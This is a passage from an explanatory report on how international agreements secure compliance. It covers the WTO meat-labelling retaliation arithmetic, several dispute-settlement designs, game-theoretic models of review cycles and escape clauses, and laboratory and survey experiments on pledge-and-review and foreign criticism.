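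The United States had until 23 May 2013 to comply. It made the labels more detailed, which it considered enough to comply. A compliance panel took 390 days instead of 90 to find that the new rule was also illegal, and the United States lost another appeal in May 2015. Canada and Mexico then asked to retaliate.

According to Bown and Brewster (2017), in *US–COOL Retaliation*, Canada estimated its lost export revenue at about 1.6 billion US dollars a year, while the United States put it at 43 million. Canada also wanted to count the losses of ranchers who had to sell at lower prices at home, which raised its claim to 2.4 billion.

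The arbitrators rejected the ranchers' losses and counted only lost exports. Their decision, the WTO's *États-Unis* (2015), defines the loss as the export revenue that Canada would have earned without the labels minus the revenue it did earn:

loss = P₁Q₁ − P₂Q₂

P₂ and Q₂ are the actual price and quantity in 2014. P₁ and Q₁ are what the price and quantity would have been without the labels, so the arbitrators had to estimate them. They began with price, using past data to measure how much the gap between Canadian and American prices had changed under the labels, after allowing for transport costs, feed prices, drought, disease and the recession. They concluded that the labels had lowered the price of feeder pigs (young pigs sold for fattening) by 9.158 Canadian dollars a head.

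They then estimated how many more pigs Canada would have sold at the higher price. The actual price was 63 dollars, so removing the labels would have raised it by about 14.5 per cent. The arbitrators used an export supply elasticity of 5.32, which means that a 1 per cent rise in price increases exports by 5.32 per cent. Exports would therefore have been about 77 per cent higher, or 3,009,397 more pigs on top of the 3,893,860 that Canada actually sold. The loss follows:

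72.158 × 6,903,257 − 63.00 × 3,893,860 ≈ 252.8 million Canadian dollars

The same method gave 274.1 million for feeder cattle, 278.0 million for cattle ready for slaughter and 249.8 million for finished pigs. In total, Canada could retaliate by up to 1,054.7 million Canadian dollars (about 805 million US dollars) a year, and Mexico by up to 227.8 million US dollars a year.

Bown and Brewster agree that the arbitrators were right to leave out the ranchers, because Canadian meatpackers and shoppers gained from the same low prices. But they would have multiplied only the lost quantity by the higher price, P₁(Q₁ − Q₂), which better fits the idea that each side should withdraw an equal amount of market access. For feeder pigs, this formula gives about 217 million Canadian dollars instead of 253 million.

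They also think that the total was implausibly large. American livestock imports from the two countries had peaked at 2.5 billion US dollars before the labels and stood at 2.9 billion in 2014, so the award implied that imports would have reached 3.9 billion that year without the labels. Livestock prices were unusually high in 2014, however, which inflates any comparison in dollars. The numbers of animals look less strange. On the arbitrators' figures, Canada would have sold about 8.3 million pigs in 2014 without the labels, fewer than the 10 million that the United States imported in 2007.

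Their more general warning is harder to answer. Extending the 1989 to 2008 trend, they projected total cattle imports of about 2.2 million head in 2015. Extending the 2004 to 2008 trend gave 4.5 million from Canada alone and none from Mexico. Both periods are defensible, and the permitted retaliation could depend on which one the arbitrators chose.

An unsigned commentary, *Cool Arbitrator Finds That Only Lost Trade Is "Recoverable"* (2015), makes the opposite criticism, that the decision counts too little of the harm. Under general international law, a state that breaks its obligations must make good all the harm it causes. The WTO never awards cash, and by counting only lost trade it lets a government continue a breach and lose less than its victims do.

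Canada prepared to put a 100 per cent surtax on American goods unrelated to meat labels, including cherries, mattresses and maple syrup, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. It never had to impose the surtax, because Congress repealed the labels for beef and pork on 18 December 2015, 11 days after the arbitrators' decision and three days before the members authorised retaliation. The timing suggests that the threat of retaliation persuaded Congress when two lost appeals had not, although the labels also had powerful American opponents, who had already delayed them for six years. The dispute lasted seven years, and the Canadian and Mexican farmers received no compensation for their losses.

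### Four other designs

States that have not given the International Court of Justice general consent in advance can still agree to send it a particular dispute, or join a treaty with a clause that sends it disputes about that treaty. The Gambia used such a clause in the Genocide Convention to sue Myanmar in 2019 over its treatment of the Rohingya. The Court held in 2022 that a party to the convention could sue without having been harmed itself.

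The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect the Court's 15 judges, and a party with no judge of its own nationality may appoint one for the case. Unlike a WTO panel, the Court can award money for past harm. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo 325 million US dollars for damage during a war in the Congo, more than 22 years after the Congo sued. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner can turn to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

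**The law of the sea.** A state that joins the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea accepts compulsory settlement of many disputes. It can choose between several courts and forms of arbitration. If the two sides have not chosen the same one, the case goes to five arbitrators. Each side appoints one and they agree on the other three. If the respondent refuses to take part, the president of the convention's own tribunal appoints the missing arbitrators so that the case can go ahead. When a state detains a foreign ship and its crew, the tribunal can decide within about a month whether the state must release them on payment of a bond.

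In exchange for this automatic consent, states got a long list of exceptions. Coastal states need not accept binding decisions about their fishing rights within 200 nautical miles of their shores. Any state can also opt out of binding settlement for disputes about sea boundaries or military activities. China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom have opted out for military activities, and the United States has never joined the convention.

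**Labour panels for single factories.** The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, includes a "rapid response" procedure to protect workers' right to organise and bargain collectively. A government files a complaint about one factory or other workplace, not a national law. After an American complaint, Mexico has ten days to say whether it will investigate and 45 days from the complaint to try to fix the problem. Meanwhile, the United States can delay the final customs settlement on the factory's goods, so the owner is uncertain about the duty from the start.

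If the governments still disagree, the agreement's secretariat draws three panellists by lot from lists that the governments have prepared. The panel can ask to visit the site, and can decide the case even if the host government refuses. A factory that has denied workers their rights can lose its low tariff, and a repeat offender's goods can be barred from the market. The first case came in 2021, when the United States complained about a disputed union vote at a General Motors plant in Silao. Within weeks Mexico agreed to a new vote, in which the workers rejected their old contract, and the dispute ended without a panel. The procedure is much less useful against American employers, because Mexico can complain only about a workplace already under an enforced order of the American labour board.

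The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention gives most of the work to an elected Executive Council of 41 governments. A state that suspects another of a breach can ask for an explanation through the Council, and the suspect has ten days to answer. It can also demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice, anywhere on the suspect's territory. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. This is a milder form of negative consensus. No government had requested a challenge inspection by the treaty's 25th anniversary in 2022.

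The Council's judgement about a breach is political. The Council can ask the state to correct the problem and can pass the matter to the conference of all the parties. The conference can suspend the state's rights under the treaty, as it did with Syria's voting rights in 2021. In grave cases either body can refer the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Two parties can take a legal dispute to the ICJ, but only if both agree. Some draft AI treaties borrow from this arrangement.

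| Procedure | Who may complain | Who chooses the decision-makers | Consent | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | Any member government | Parties, or the director-general if they disagree | Given on joining | Order to comply; retaliation equal to lost trade |
| ICJ | States | UN bodies elect judges; a party may add one | Separate from UN membership | Binding judgment, including money |
| Law of the sea arbitration | Mainly states | Parties, or the tribunal's president | Given on joining, with exceptions | Binding award, including money |
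| North American labour panels | Governments, often after a union's petition | Lot, from agreed lists | Given on joining | Higher duties or exclusion for one factory's goods |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any party | Parties elect the Council | Given on joining; ICJ only by agreement | Loss of treaty rights; referral to the UN |

### The choices behind the designs

Consent in advance matters most in serious disputes, because a government accused of a grave breach has little reason to agree to a trial. But governments are more careful about what they sign when they cannot refuse a case later. They secured a compulsory procedure for the law of the sea by excluding military disputes from it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which deals directly with a military subject, leaves binding adjudication optional.

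Who may complain should depend on the kind of harm. A trade barrier has identifiable victims with money at stake, so someone will usually sue. When the harm is spread thinly, a rule like the one in the *Gambia* case makes a complaint by some state more likely, though few governments will spend money and risk goodwill on a case that brings them no direct benefit.

Appointment rules need a fallback in case a party refuses to cooperate, and the Appellate Body had none. The fallback can be to draw lots or to let a named official choose, as long as the lists and the official exist.

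Remedies differ mainly in whom they harm. WTO retaliation raises prices for the winning country's own consumers and hurts exporters in the losing country who had no part in the breach. It also puts little pressure on the loser when the winner is a small country whose market the loser can do without. Under the labour panels, the penalty falls on the factory that broke the rules, which is possible only because the obligation can be traced to a single site whose goods cross a border.

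### Security exceptions

A compulsory procedure is much weaker if the respondent can take a dispute outside the rules by calling it a matter of national security. GATT's Article XXI, which the WTO kept, allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or the arms trade, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The article also lets a government withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm those interests, which can leave a panel without enough evidence.

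The United States reads the words "which it considers" to mean that a government is the sole judge of its own case. In 2019 a WTO panel rejected that view in a dispute about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail. It held that a panel must decide for itself whether an emergency exists. If one does, the government can largely decide what is necessary, provided it acts in good faith and the measure has some plausible connection to the emergency. Russia won on that test, since its relations with Ukraine had plainly broken down by 2014. In 2022 other panels applied similar reasoning to American tariffs on steel and aluminium and found no emergency. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the appeal.

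Small differences in wording can decide how much a panel may examine. In 1986 the ICJ interpreted a treaty between the United States and Nicaragua that exempted measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. Because the treaty did not contain the words "it considers", the Court ruled that it could judge necessity itself. The 2020 North American agreement keeps GATT's phrase "it considers necessary" but drops GATT's list of circumstances, so a panel can test almost nothing except good faith. Many governments already treat frontier AI as a security matter, so a similar clause in an agreement on it could excuse nearly any breach.

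The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exception, because states could use one to excuse the conduct the treaty bans. During a challenge inspection, a government may cover equipment and restrict access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must try to satisfy the inspectors by other means. A government that believes extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests can leave the treaty on 90 days' notice.

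## Theories of why states comply

Reviews and rulings matter only if they change what governments do, and scholars disagree about why governments keep their promises. The managerial school holds that most governments intend to comply and fail because they are unsure what is required or unable to do it. The enforcement school holds that governments readily keep undemanding promises but will break demanding ones unless they would lose more than they gain by doing so.

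### Innocent mistakes or easy promises

Chayes and Chayes (1993) set out the managerial view in *On Compliance*. They assume that states tend to comply, but admit that nobody can prove it. There is no clear way, for example, to count Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They find the assumption plausible because governments help to write the treaties they sign, and because officials mostly follow established rules instead of weighing the advantages and disadvantages again each time.

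Chayes and Chayes argue that most apparent breaches have innocent causes. Some rules are ambiguous. GATT banned import quotas, so the Nixon administration's trade lawyers arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their own exports "voluntarily", and it was arguable whether that broke the rule. Some governments lack the means to comply. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of ozone-destroying chemicals, and most of the rest were developing countries that needed technical help to do so. Some obligations take years to meet. Cutting sulphur emissions, for example, means changing what power stations and drivers do. Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly and of doubtful use, and they expect treaties to survive some cheating, much as American highways function with the average driver perhaps ten miles an hour over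 the limit.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but think it proves little. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras still make few mistakes after a 75 per cent cut in rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She hasn't noticed that the orchestras now play easier music. States may likewise choose treaties that they can keep without enforcement. The important measure is a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

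Many celebrated treaties look shallow by that measure. The SALT II arms agreement of 1979 allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent, and most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was far more ambitious, and its parties broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and an Italian cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. Ambiguity and lack of capacity can explain little of this noncompliance.

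The argument that deep cooperation needs enforcement is weakest for the arms treaties from the end of the Cold War, which required deep cuts but had no real provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the collapse of Soviet power had already changed what Moscow wanted. They may be right, but depth then depends on what states would have done without the treaty, which makes it as hard to measure as effectiveness.

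Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times that amount. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school points out that inspectors can see a tank but not a discharge at night in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about 20,000 dollars a day. The new rule probably needed both easy inspection and the threat of detention to work.

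If Chayes and Chayes are right, peer review should resolve most noncompliance, because reviewers can find out that a ministry has misread a clause or has too few inspectors, and can arrange help. Dispute panels would mainly settle what unclear rules mean, and losing states would usually comply without a threat of retaliation. If Downs and colleagues are right, a review will change a state's conduct only where others react to its findings, as banks do when they turn clients away after a FATF review. Panels would need heavier penalties as treaties required states to change their conduct more.

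Their theory also requires those penalties to be at least as large as the offender's gain from the breach, regardless of the victim's loss. WTO arbitrators base the retaliation they allow on the victim's lost trade, so it could be too small to deter some breaches and larger than necessary for others.

In a later review of research on treaty violations, Simmons found that the debate between schools had subsided as scholars turned to measurement. But the disagreement still affects how agreements are designed, because a drafter with a limited budget has to choose between paying to help states comply and building a credible threat of punishment.

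### A repeated game

The enforcement argument is based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma model. Suppose two states have agreed not to build a certain weapon, and in each period each state decides whether to keep the agreement. If both keep it, each gets 3 points. A state that cheats while the other complies gets 5. Once the other state discovers the cheating, the agreement collapses for good and each state gets 1 point in every later period.

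The result depends on how much governments care about the future, which the discount factor, δ, measures. A government with a δ of 0.9 values a point due next period at 0.9 of a point today.

A state that always keeps the agreement earns

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If the other side discovers cheating after one period, a state that cheats earns 5 once and 1 ever after:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

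Restraint yields at least as much as cheating if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. Two reasonably patient states can therefore keep an agreement without a court or police force. They must be more patient if cheating is more tempting. If cheating yielded 9 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 0.75.

Now suppose that cheating takes L periods to discover. The cheater earns 5 in each of those periods before dropping to 1, which is worth

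5(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + δ^L/(1 − δ)

Restraint is worthwhile if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^L. This requires δ^L ≥ 0.5, or δ ≥ 0.5^(1/L), which is about 0.84 for L = 4. If each period is a year, the thresholds are as follows.

| Years until others discover cheating | Lowest δ at which restraint pays | Equivalent yearly interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 19% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 12% |
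| 10 | 0.93 | 7% |

A government that discounts the future at more than the rate in the last column will cheat.

### What the game implies for review cycles

If a scheduled review is the only way to discover a breach, L is the full length of the cycle, because a state can start cheating the day after the reviewers leave. Writing and discussing the report adds more time.

Even a six-year review cycle may be short enough to deter cheating among governments that expect to deal with one another for decades. But the discount factor, δ, also depends on how likely a government thinks the agreement is to last. A government that sees a one-in-four chance each year of the agreement ending even if it complies has a δ of at most 0.75, and will comply only if others would discover cheating within two years.

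Unpredictable reviews deter cheating slightly better than scheduled ones for the same effort. If reviewers have a one-in-four chance of catching a cheat each year, they take four years on average, but the patience threshold for compliance falls from 0.84 to 0.80. It falls because the cheat might be caught in the first year, and an impatient government gives early losses the most weight.

The model assumes that the review will find the breach, but a state with months of notice may be able to stop or hide what it is doing. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai observes that scholars relied on this model for years without explaining how treaty bodies get their information, although the arrangements differ enormously. The model also leaves out false alarms and disagreements about what the rules mean, so panels have no role in it. Finally, it overlooks the possibility that, in an agreement with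 many parties, each may leave the burden of punishment to the others.

The argument also assumes that the payoffs stay fixed. If a few years of cheating gave a state a lasting lead, so that it earned 3 or more even after the agreement collapsed, no discount factor would be high enough to deter it. Governments that see frontier AI as a race may fear this kind of outcome.

Governments seldom abandon a treaty over one breach. The Soviet Union built a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory. As Chayes and Chayes recount, the United States kept the treaty in force and linked progress on future arms agreements to resolving the dispute. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

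### Escape clauses and limited penalties

Threatening permanent collapse does no harm in the simple model, because nobody cheats and the threat is never carried out. But if governments sometimes breach an agreement under pressure, a single breach would end it permanently. Shorter punishments avoid this and require only a little more patience. If the other side discovers cheating after one period and the two states return to cooperation after two periods of punishment, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.62. With three periods of punishment the threshold is 0.54, close to the 0.5 for permanent collapse.

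However, short punishments cannot support very deep agreements. Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty, using a discount factor (δ) of 0.95. Two periods of punishment were enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut in tariffs. Even endless punishment could sustain a cut of no more than 37.19 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grew faster than the benefits of the treaty as the cuts deepened.

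*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) examines escape clauses, which let a government temporarily suspend an obligation without breaking the agreement, as long as it gives something up in return. These clauses are valuable because governments cannot predict political pressure. For instance, an industry may collapse just before an election and demand protection from imports.

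The price has to fall within a certain range. Take the game above with a δ of 0.8. Collapse would cost a state 2 points in every later period, which is worth 8 points today. In a normal year cheating gains 2, so the state complies. In a crisis cheating might gain 10, and the state would wreck the agreement to get it. Suppose that it could instead pay 5 to escape for one period. In a normal year escape would lose it 3 points, so it would comply. In a crisis escape would gain it 5 points and preserve the agreement, whereas cheating would gain 10 and lose 8. At a price of 1 it would escape every year, and at a price of 9 it would go back to cheating in a crisis. (These sums ignore the effect of future crises on the value of the agreement.)

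Trade law offers some evidence that governments use exceptions less when they must compensate others for doing so. A government that uses GATT's main escape clause must compensate the exporters it hurts or accept equivalent retaliation. American industries and officials started only 92 cases under the matching domestic law between 1975 and 1990, and 13 industries won protection. Governments can instead impose duties on "dumped" imports, which require no compensation. Governments worldwide had used these duties more than 2,000 times since 1970. The two figures cover different countries and periods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

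Buzard's *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* argues that an ordinary escape clause loses its value if industries create political pressure to trigger it. This may be why the WTO ties its safeguards to measurable economic conditions. Bagwell and Staiger's *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (2005) examines the related problem that only the government knows how much pressure it faces. Requiring a government to give something up when it uses the clause also helps here, because exaggerating the pressure does not exempt it.

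Rosendorff and Milner seem to contradict Downs and colleagues, since they want a penalty small enough that governments will sometimes breach and accept it. The two arguments are compatible if the agreement reserves severe punishment for states that breach and refuse the smaller penalty. Letting states temporarily suspend a commitment works for tariffs, which a government can lower again afterwards. It would work much less well for a ban on a dangerous experiment, because the harm may occur during the suspension.

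### Why states refuse binding panels

Most states that want each other to comply do not welcome dispute panels, even though they should if a ruling makes a state lose more by cheating. Guzman (2002), in *The Cost of Credibility*, examined 100 treaties from the United Nations' published series and found compulsory dispute settlement in only 20.

He rejects two common explanations for why governments avoid panels. Governments may say that they prefer to negotiate, but a panel does not stop them from doing so, since between 35 and 40 per cent of WTO complaints ended in a settlement before the panel stage. They may also fear losing, but a state that expects to win about as often as it loses has little reason to avoid panels in general.

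Guzman's own explanation is that when a panel harms the losing state's reputation, the winner receives nothing, whereas damages awarded by a domestic court go to the winner. The loser finds it harder to make agreements in future, so the two states are jointly worse off. Neither knows at signing which of them will breach, so both count this joint loss as a drawback of the clause.

Suppose that a breach leaves two states 8 points worse off in total than compliance would, and that the state that loses a ruling also loses 3 points in reputation. If a treaty is easy to comply with, a panel might raise the chance of compliance from 80 to 90 per cent. The states then gain 0.8 points on average from better compliance and lose 0.3 from rulings (a 10 per cent chance of losing 3), so they want the panel. If the treaty is hard to comply with, a panel might raise the chance from 40 to 50 per cent. The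 average gain is still 0.8, but the average loss from rulings is 1.5 (a 50 per cent chance of losing 3), so the states do without the panel. States therefore tend to leave panels out of the agreements they are most likely to break.

Guzman also expects panels to be more common in agreements with low stakes or many parties, and where tribunals seldom make mistakes. His survey only partly fits these predictions, because 12 of the 20 treaties with compulsory procedures were investment treaties between two states. However, investment tribunals usually award money, and Guzman recommends such transfers because they avoid the joint loss.

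His theory also takes a narrow view of reputation, because a ruling that exposes an unreliable state hurts the two parties but helps every other government that might deal with that state. In a treaty with a hundred members, most of those governments have a say in the design. Guzman (2003) later applied similar reasoning to monitoring, which also increases what a state loses by violating an agreement. Governments may therefore resist thorough peer review for the same reason they resist a dispute panel.

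### Who should control the judges

States that accept a tribunal must decide how much control to keep over it. *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (Posner and Yoo, 2005) calls a tribunal dependent if the parties appoint its members for a single dispute. Members of an independent tribunal have fixed terms and protected salaries, and states cannot refuse its jurisdiction case by case.

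Posner and Yoo argue that dependent tribunals work better than independent ones, because an arbitrator who wants another appointment has to produce a decision that both governments can accept. A permanent judge is freer to follow moral ideals or favour outsiders, and governments may then ignore the judgment or stop using the court. Posner and Yoo compared six systems, including the ICJ, GATT, the WTO and two European courts, and found no sign that independence improved results. They attribute the success of the European Court of Justice to Europe's unusual political and economic unity.

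Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, reply that the evidence suggests the opposite. In Posner and Yoo's own comparison, the three tribunals that scored highest for effectiveness were also the three most independent: the two European courts and the WTO's Appellate Body. Helfer and Slaughter add that Posner and Yoo omit many independent tribunals, confuse compliance with effectiveness, and ignore whether private citizens can bring cases, which may matter as much as independence. The comparison also cannot explain why governments keep creating independent courts.

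Under the theory of "constrained independence", governments give up control over individual cases so that others will believe their promises. They keep indirect control through appointments, the design of the court and political pressure, and professional standards also constrain judges. The arrangement makes most sense in agreements with many members, where a panel that pleased the two disputing governments might weaken a rule that protects the other members.

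Six systems are too few to settle the matter statistically, and courts in closely united regions may succeed for other reasons. Later events partly support each side. The United States disabled the Appellate Body because it was dissatisfied with the body's independent judges, which is the danger that Posner and Yoo describe. But choosing the arbitrators evidently does not reconcile every government to losing. Investment cases usually go to arbitrators appointed for one dispute, yet losing states have also withdrawn from investment treaties, a pattern that *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2025) examines.

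### Candour and consequences

Peer review depends heavily on what governments disclose, and penalties give them a reason to disclose less. Suppose a regulator discovers a serious fault in its own system. If it reports the fault, the country will receive a penalty of 10 points. If it stays silent, the reviewers have a 30 per cent chance of finding the fault anyway, so the expected penalty is 3 points. The government will report the fault only if it expects help worth at least 7 points in return. Doubling the penalty raises that threshold to 14 points, because the expected penalty becomes 20 for reporting and 6 for staying silent.

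One solution is to remove the penalty, as the WTO does in its trade policy reviews. This works best for the failures that Chayes and Chayes describe, where a government wants to comply but needs advice. A government that is breaking the rules on purpose has no more reason to confess than before, and without a penalty the review loses most of its power to deter violations.

Treating disclosed faults more leniently than hidden ones keeps some of that power. Suppose a government would lose 2 points for a fault it disclosed and 10 for one it was caught hiding. With a 30 per cent chance of discovery, hiding the fault would lose it 3 points on average, so it would do better to disclose. The method fails if discovery is too unlikely. At 10 per cent, the average loss from hiding the fault would be only 1 point. Leniency therefore needs an independent source of information, such as inspections, whistle-blowers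 or other governments' reports.

Drafters can also choose obligations that can be checked without much candour from the party being checked. The rule about tankers' ballast tanks worked partly because a port official could check it without trusting the ship's owner. Drafters can also put the burden of proof on the country, as FATF does. This is easier when a government has to show that it did something, such as prosecute money launderers, than when it has to show that it did not do something, such as run a secret laboratory.

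### Secret intelligence

The best evidence of a secret breach often comes from another government's spies or satellites, and that government may not want to share it. Publishing a photograph or an intercepted call can reveal how the government obtained it and help the cheating state hide its activities better. But without evidence, other governments may dismiss the accusation as politically motivated.

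A government with intelligence that another state is violating an agreement may hesitate to reveal it, because doing so could expose its sources. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a disclosure dilemma in their 2020 book *Secrets in Global Governance*. They argue that an international body can ease it if governments trust the body to keep secrets. The body receives the intelligence in confidence, checks it and announces its own conclusion, which carries more weight than an accusation from a rival. The International Atomic Energy Agency became more willing to use such intelligence after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors in Iraq uncovered a nuclear weapons programme that routine checks had missed.

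In the repeated game, intelligence reveals violations sooner. A tip that cuts the delay from four years to one lowers the discount factor needed to sustain compliance from 0.84 to 0.5, even if the review cycle stays the same. Intelligence also gives a government less reason to stay silent, since it cannot know what others have already seen.

Only a few governments have large intelligence services, and they choose what to pass on. A body that relies on them may investigate their rivals closely and their friends hardly at all. Intelligence can also be wrong, as it was about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and an accused state cannot easily answer evidence it is not allowed to see. The safest course is for the body to use intelligence to decide where to look and to base its findings on what its own inspectors discover. A body with no right to inspect must either trust the government that supplied the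 intelligence or do nothing.

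## Experiments and surveys

Most peer reviews end in criticism and carry no penalty, so they can change conduct only if governments or their voters care about criticism. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested in a laboratory whether review changes conduct. Players made promises, graded one another and spent real money, so the experiment could measure the effect of review on promises separately from its effect on contributions.

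### A laboratory game of pledge and review

The 195 participants were students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of five. Each student had five black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth 1 euro each, and could keep each chip or put it into a common pool. Every chip in the pool, of either colour, paid 5 cents to each player. If the pool ended with 50 chips or fewer, every player lost 20 euros. Above 50, the chance of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100 chips, when all players had contributed all their chips. The loss stood for catastrophic climate change and the red chips for expensive measures such as removing carbon dioxide from the air, but the instructions did not mention the climate.

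A group had only 25 black chips, so it could not get past 50 without red ones. Suppose that the pool holds 60 chips and a player adds a red one. This lowers the chance of the loss by two percentage points, which is worth 40 cents to each player, and pays each of them another 5 cents. The group gains 2.25 euros, but the player who gave up 1 euro gets back only 45 cents. If all five kept all their chips, each would go home with 14.50 euros, compared with 24 euros if they contributed everything. (Both figures include a starting sum that players could not contribute.)

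Each group first set a target, the median of its members' proposals. The players then made individual pledges and contributed in two rounds. The target and pledges were not binding, but everyone could see what the others had pledged and given. In three of the four versions of the game, players also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and saw the average grade each had received. The grading took place after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions, or at the end, depending on the version. The grades did not affect anyone's winnings.

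Without a review, players proposed an average target of about 79 chips. A review right after the pledges or at the end raised the proposals by about 13 chips. Pledges also rose in all three review versions, though the evidence was weaker. Contributions hardly changed when the review came after the pledges or between the rounds. When it came at the end, they were 19 per cent higher than without a review, which lowered the average chance of the loss from 84 to 62 per cent. But a gap that large would appear by luck about one time in nine even if review had no effect.

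The review seems to have raised contributions only indirectly. Higher targets led to higher pledges, and higher pledges led players to expect more from one another. Players contributed 0.31 chips more for each extra chip they had pledged, and 0.77 more for each extra chip they expected the others to give on average. By these estimates, a target 13 chips higher would raise contributions by about two chips per player, excluding direct effects that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

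The timing of the review also changed what earned a good grade. When players graded pledges before anyone had contributed, a bigger pledge earned a better grade. At the end, a bigger pledge earned a worse grade for the same contribution, because many people who had promised a lot had not delivered. A review of plans may therefore encourage governments to promise more than they will do, unless a review of the results follows. Players also graded themselves more generously than they graded others. In the final review, they gave themselves 2.4 on average and received 3.6 from others, where a lower grade is better.

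Grades did little to restrain free riders. Of the 39 groups, 11 contributed at least 75 chips, and only one member across all 11 gave five chips or fewer in the first round. The six groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer had an average of 1.7 such members each, and the other players in those groups responded by cutting their own contributions.

With only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The students played once for money and were identified only by letters on a screen, so a bad grade could not harm them later, whereas a government that cheats will face the same partners again. This probably made review look weaker than it is. On the other hand, reviewers in the game had perfect information about every contribution, which real reviewers never have. A student risking a few euros also differs greatly from a minister who has to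 answer to voters, industries and colleagues.

Results also depend on the game. In a laboratory test of a different bargaining model, pledge and review improved the outcome in every setting, apparently because it let cautious players find out without risk whether their partners would cooperate. Adding a penalty does not always help either. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, players could link cooperation on trade to cooperation on a public good such as a stable climate. Linking the two helped or hurt depending on how much the players stood to gain from trade.

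### Foreign criticism and public approval

Governments may care about a bad review because their voters do. Tingley and Tomz (2022) examined this with four survey experiments on American adults in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*. In the main experiment, 2,884 people read that a future US government had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 per cent. They were then randomly assigned to read that the government had passed no new laws, or laws that would cut emissions by 5 or 25 per cent. Half also read that many countries had criticised the United States and said it should be ashamed of itself. Everyone then said whether they approved of what the government had done.

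| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as pledged | 73% | 70% |

Criticism from other countries lowered approval only when the government had kept part of its promise. Few people approved of a government that did nothing, so criticism could hardly lower its approval further, and most people saw no reason to condemn a government that had kept its word. Without criticism, a small cut earned a government most of the approval that a large one did, and moving from partial to full compliance would gain it 9 points. If other countries criticised it only when it fell short, the gain would be about 30 points.

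Criticism of the 5 per cent cut lowered approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. The source of the criticism made little difference. In an experiment with 2,878 people in January 2021, criticism from allies, from other countries or from both lowered approval by 13 to 19 points.

The government's reply mattered more. Criticism lowered approval of the 5 per cent cut by 22 points when the government said nothing, but by only 8 points among the 1,160 people who read that it had apologised and promised to do better. The fall was 16 points among another 1,214 people, who read a defiant reply saying that other countries had no right to meddle and were trying to hurt or control the United States. An apology is therefore an easy way to avoid most of the loss of public approval from a bad review, at least the first time. It might work less well after a second review found that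 nothing had changed, but the experiments did not follow participants over time.

*Strategies of Contestation* describes a similar experiment about breaches of agreements on torture, trade and chemical weapons, and also finds that governments can soften the public's reaction by how they respond.

These figures show how people react when they hear about foreign criticism, but many voters never will. FATF's reports, for example, run to hundreds of pages and are written for specialists. Tingley and Tomz accept this limitation and describe their results as potential effects. Approval in a survey also may not translate into policy, since few people choose a government mainly on whether it kept an emissions pledge.

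Joining an agreement may itself change public opinion. Earlier experiments in *International commitments and domestic opinion* (Tingley and Tomz, 2020) found that Americans were much more willing to support emission controls if their government had joined the Paris Agreement, even though each country sets its own targets and nobody can enforce them.

### When voters already have an opinion

People may care much less that a policy breaks an international agreement if they like the policy. *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin, 2014) used an experiment on trade to separate reactions to the broken agreement from reactions to the policy. According to a 2012 draft, Chaudoin recruited about 3,500 Americans through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. All of them read about a fictional American maker of metal brackets that was losing customers to a cheaper European rival and would have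 to lay off workers unless the president restricted imports.

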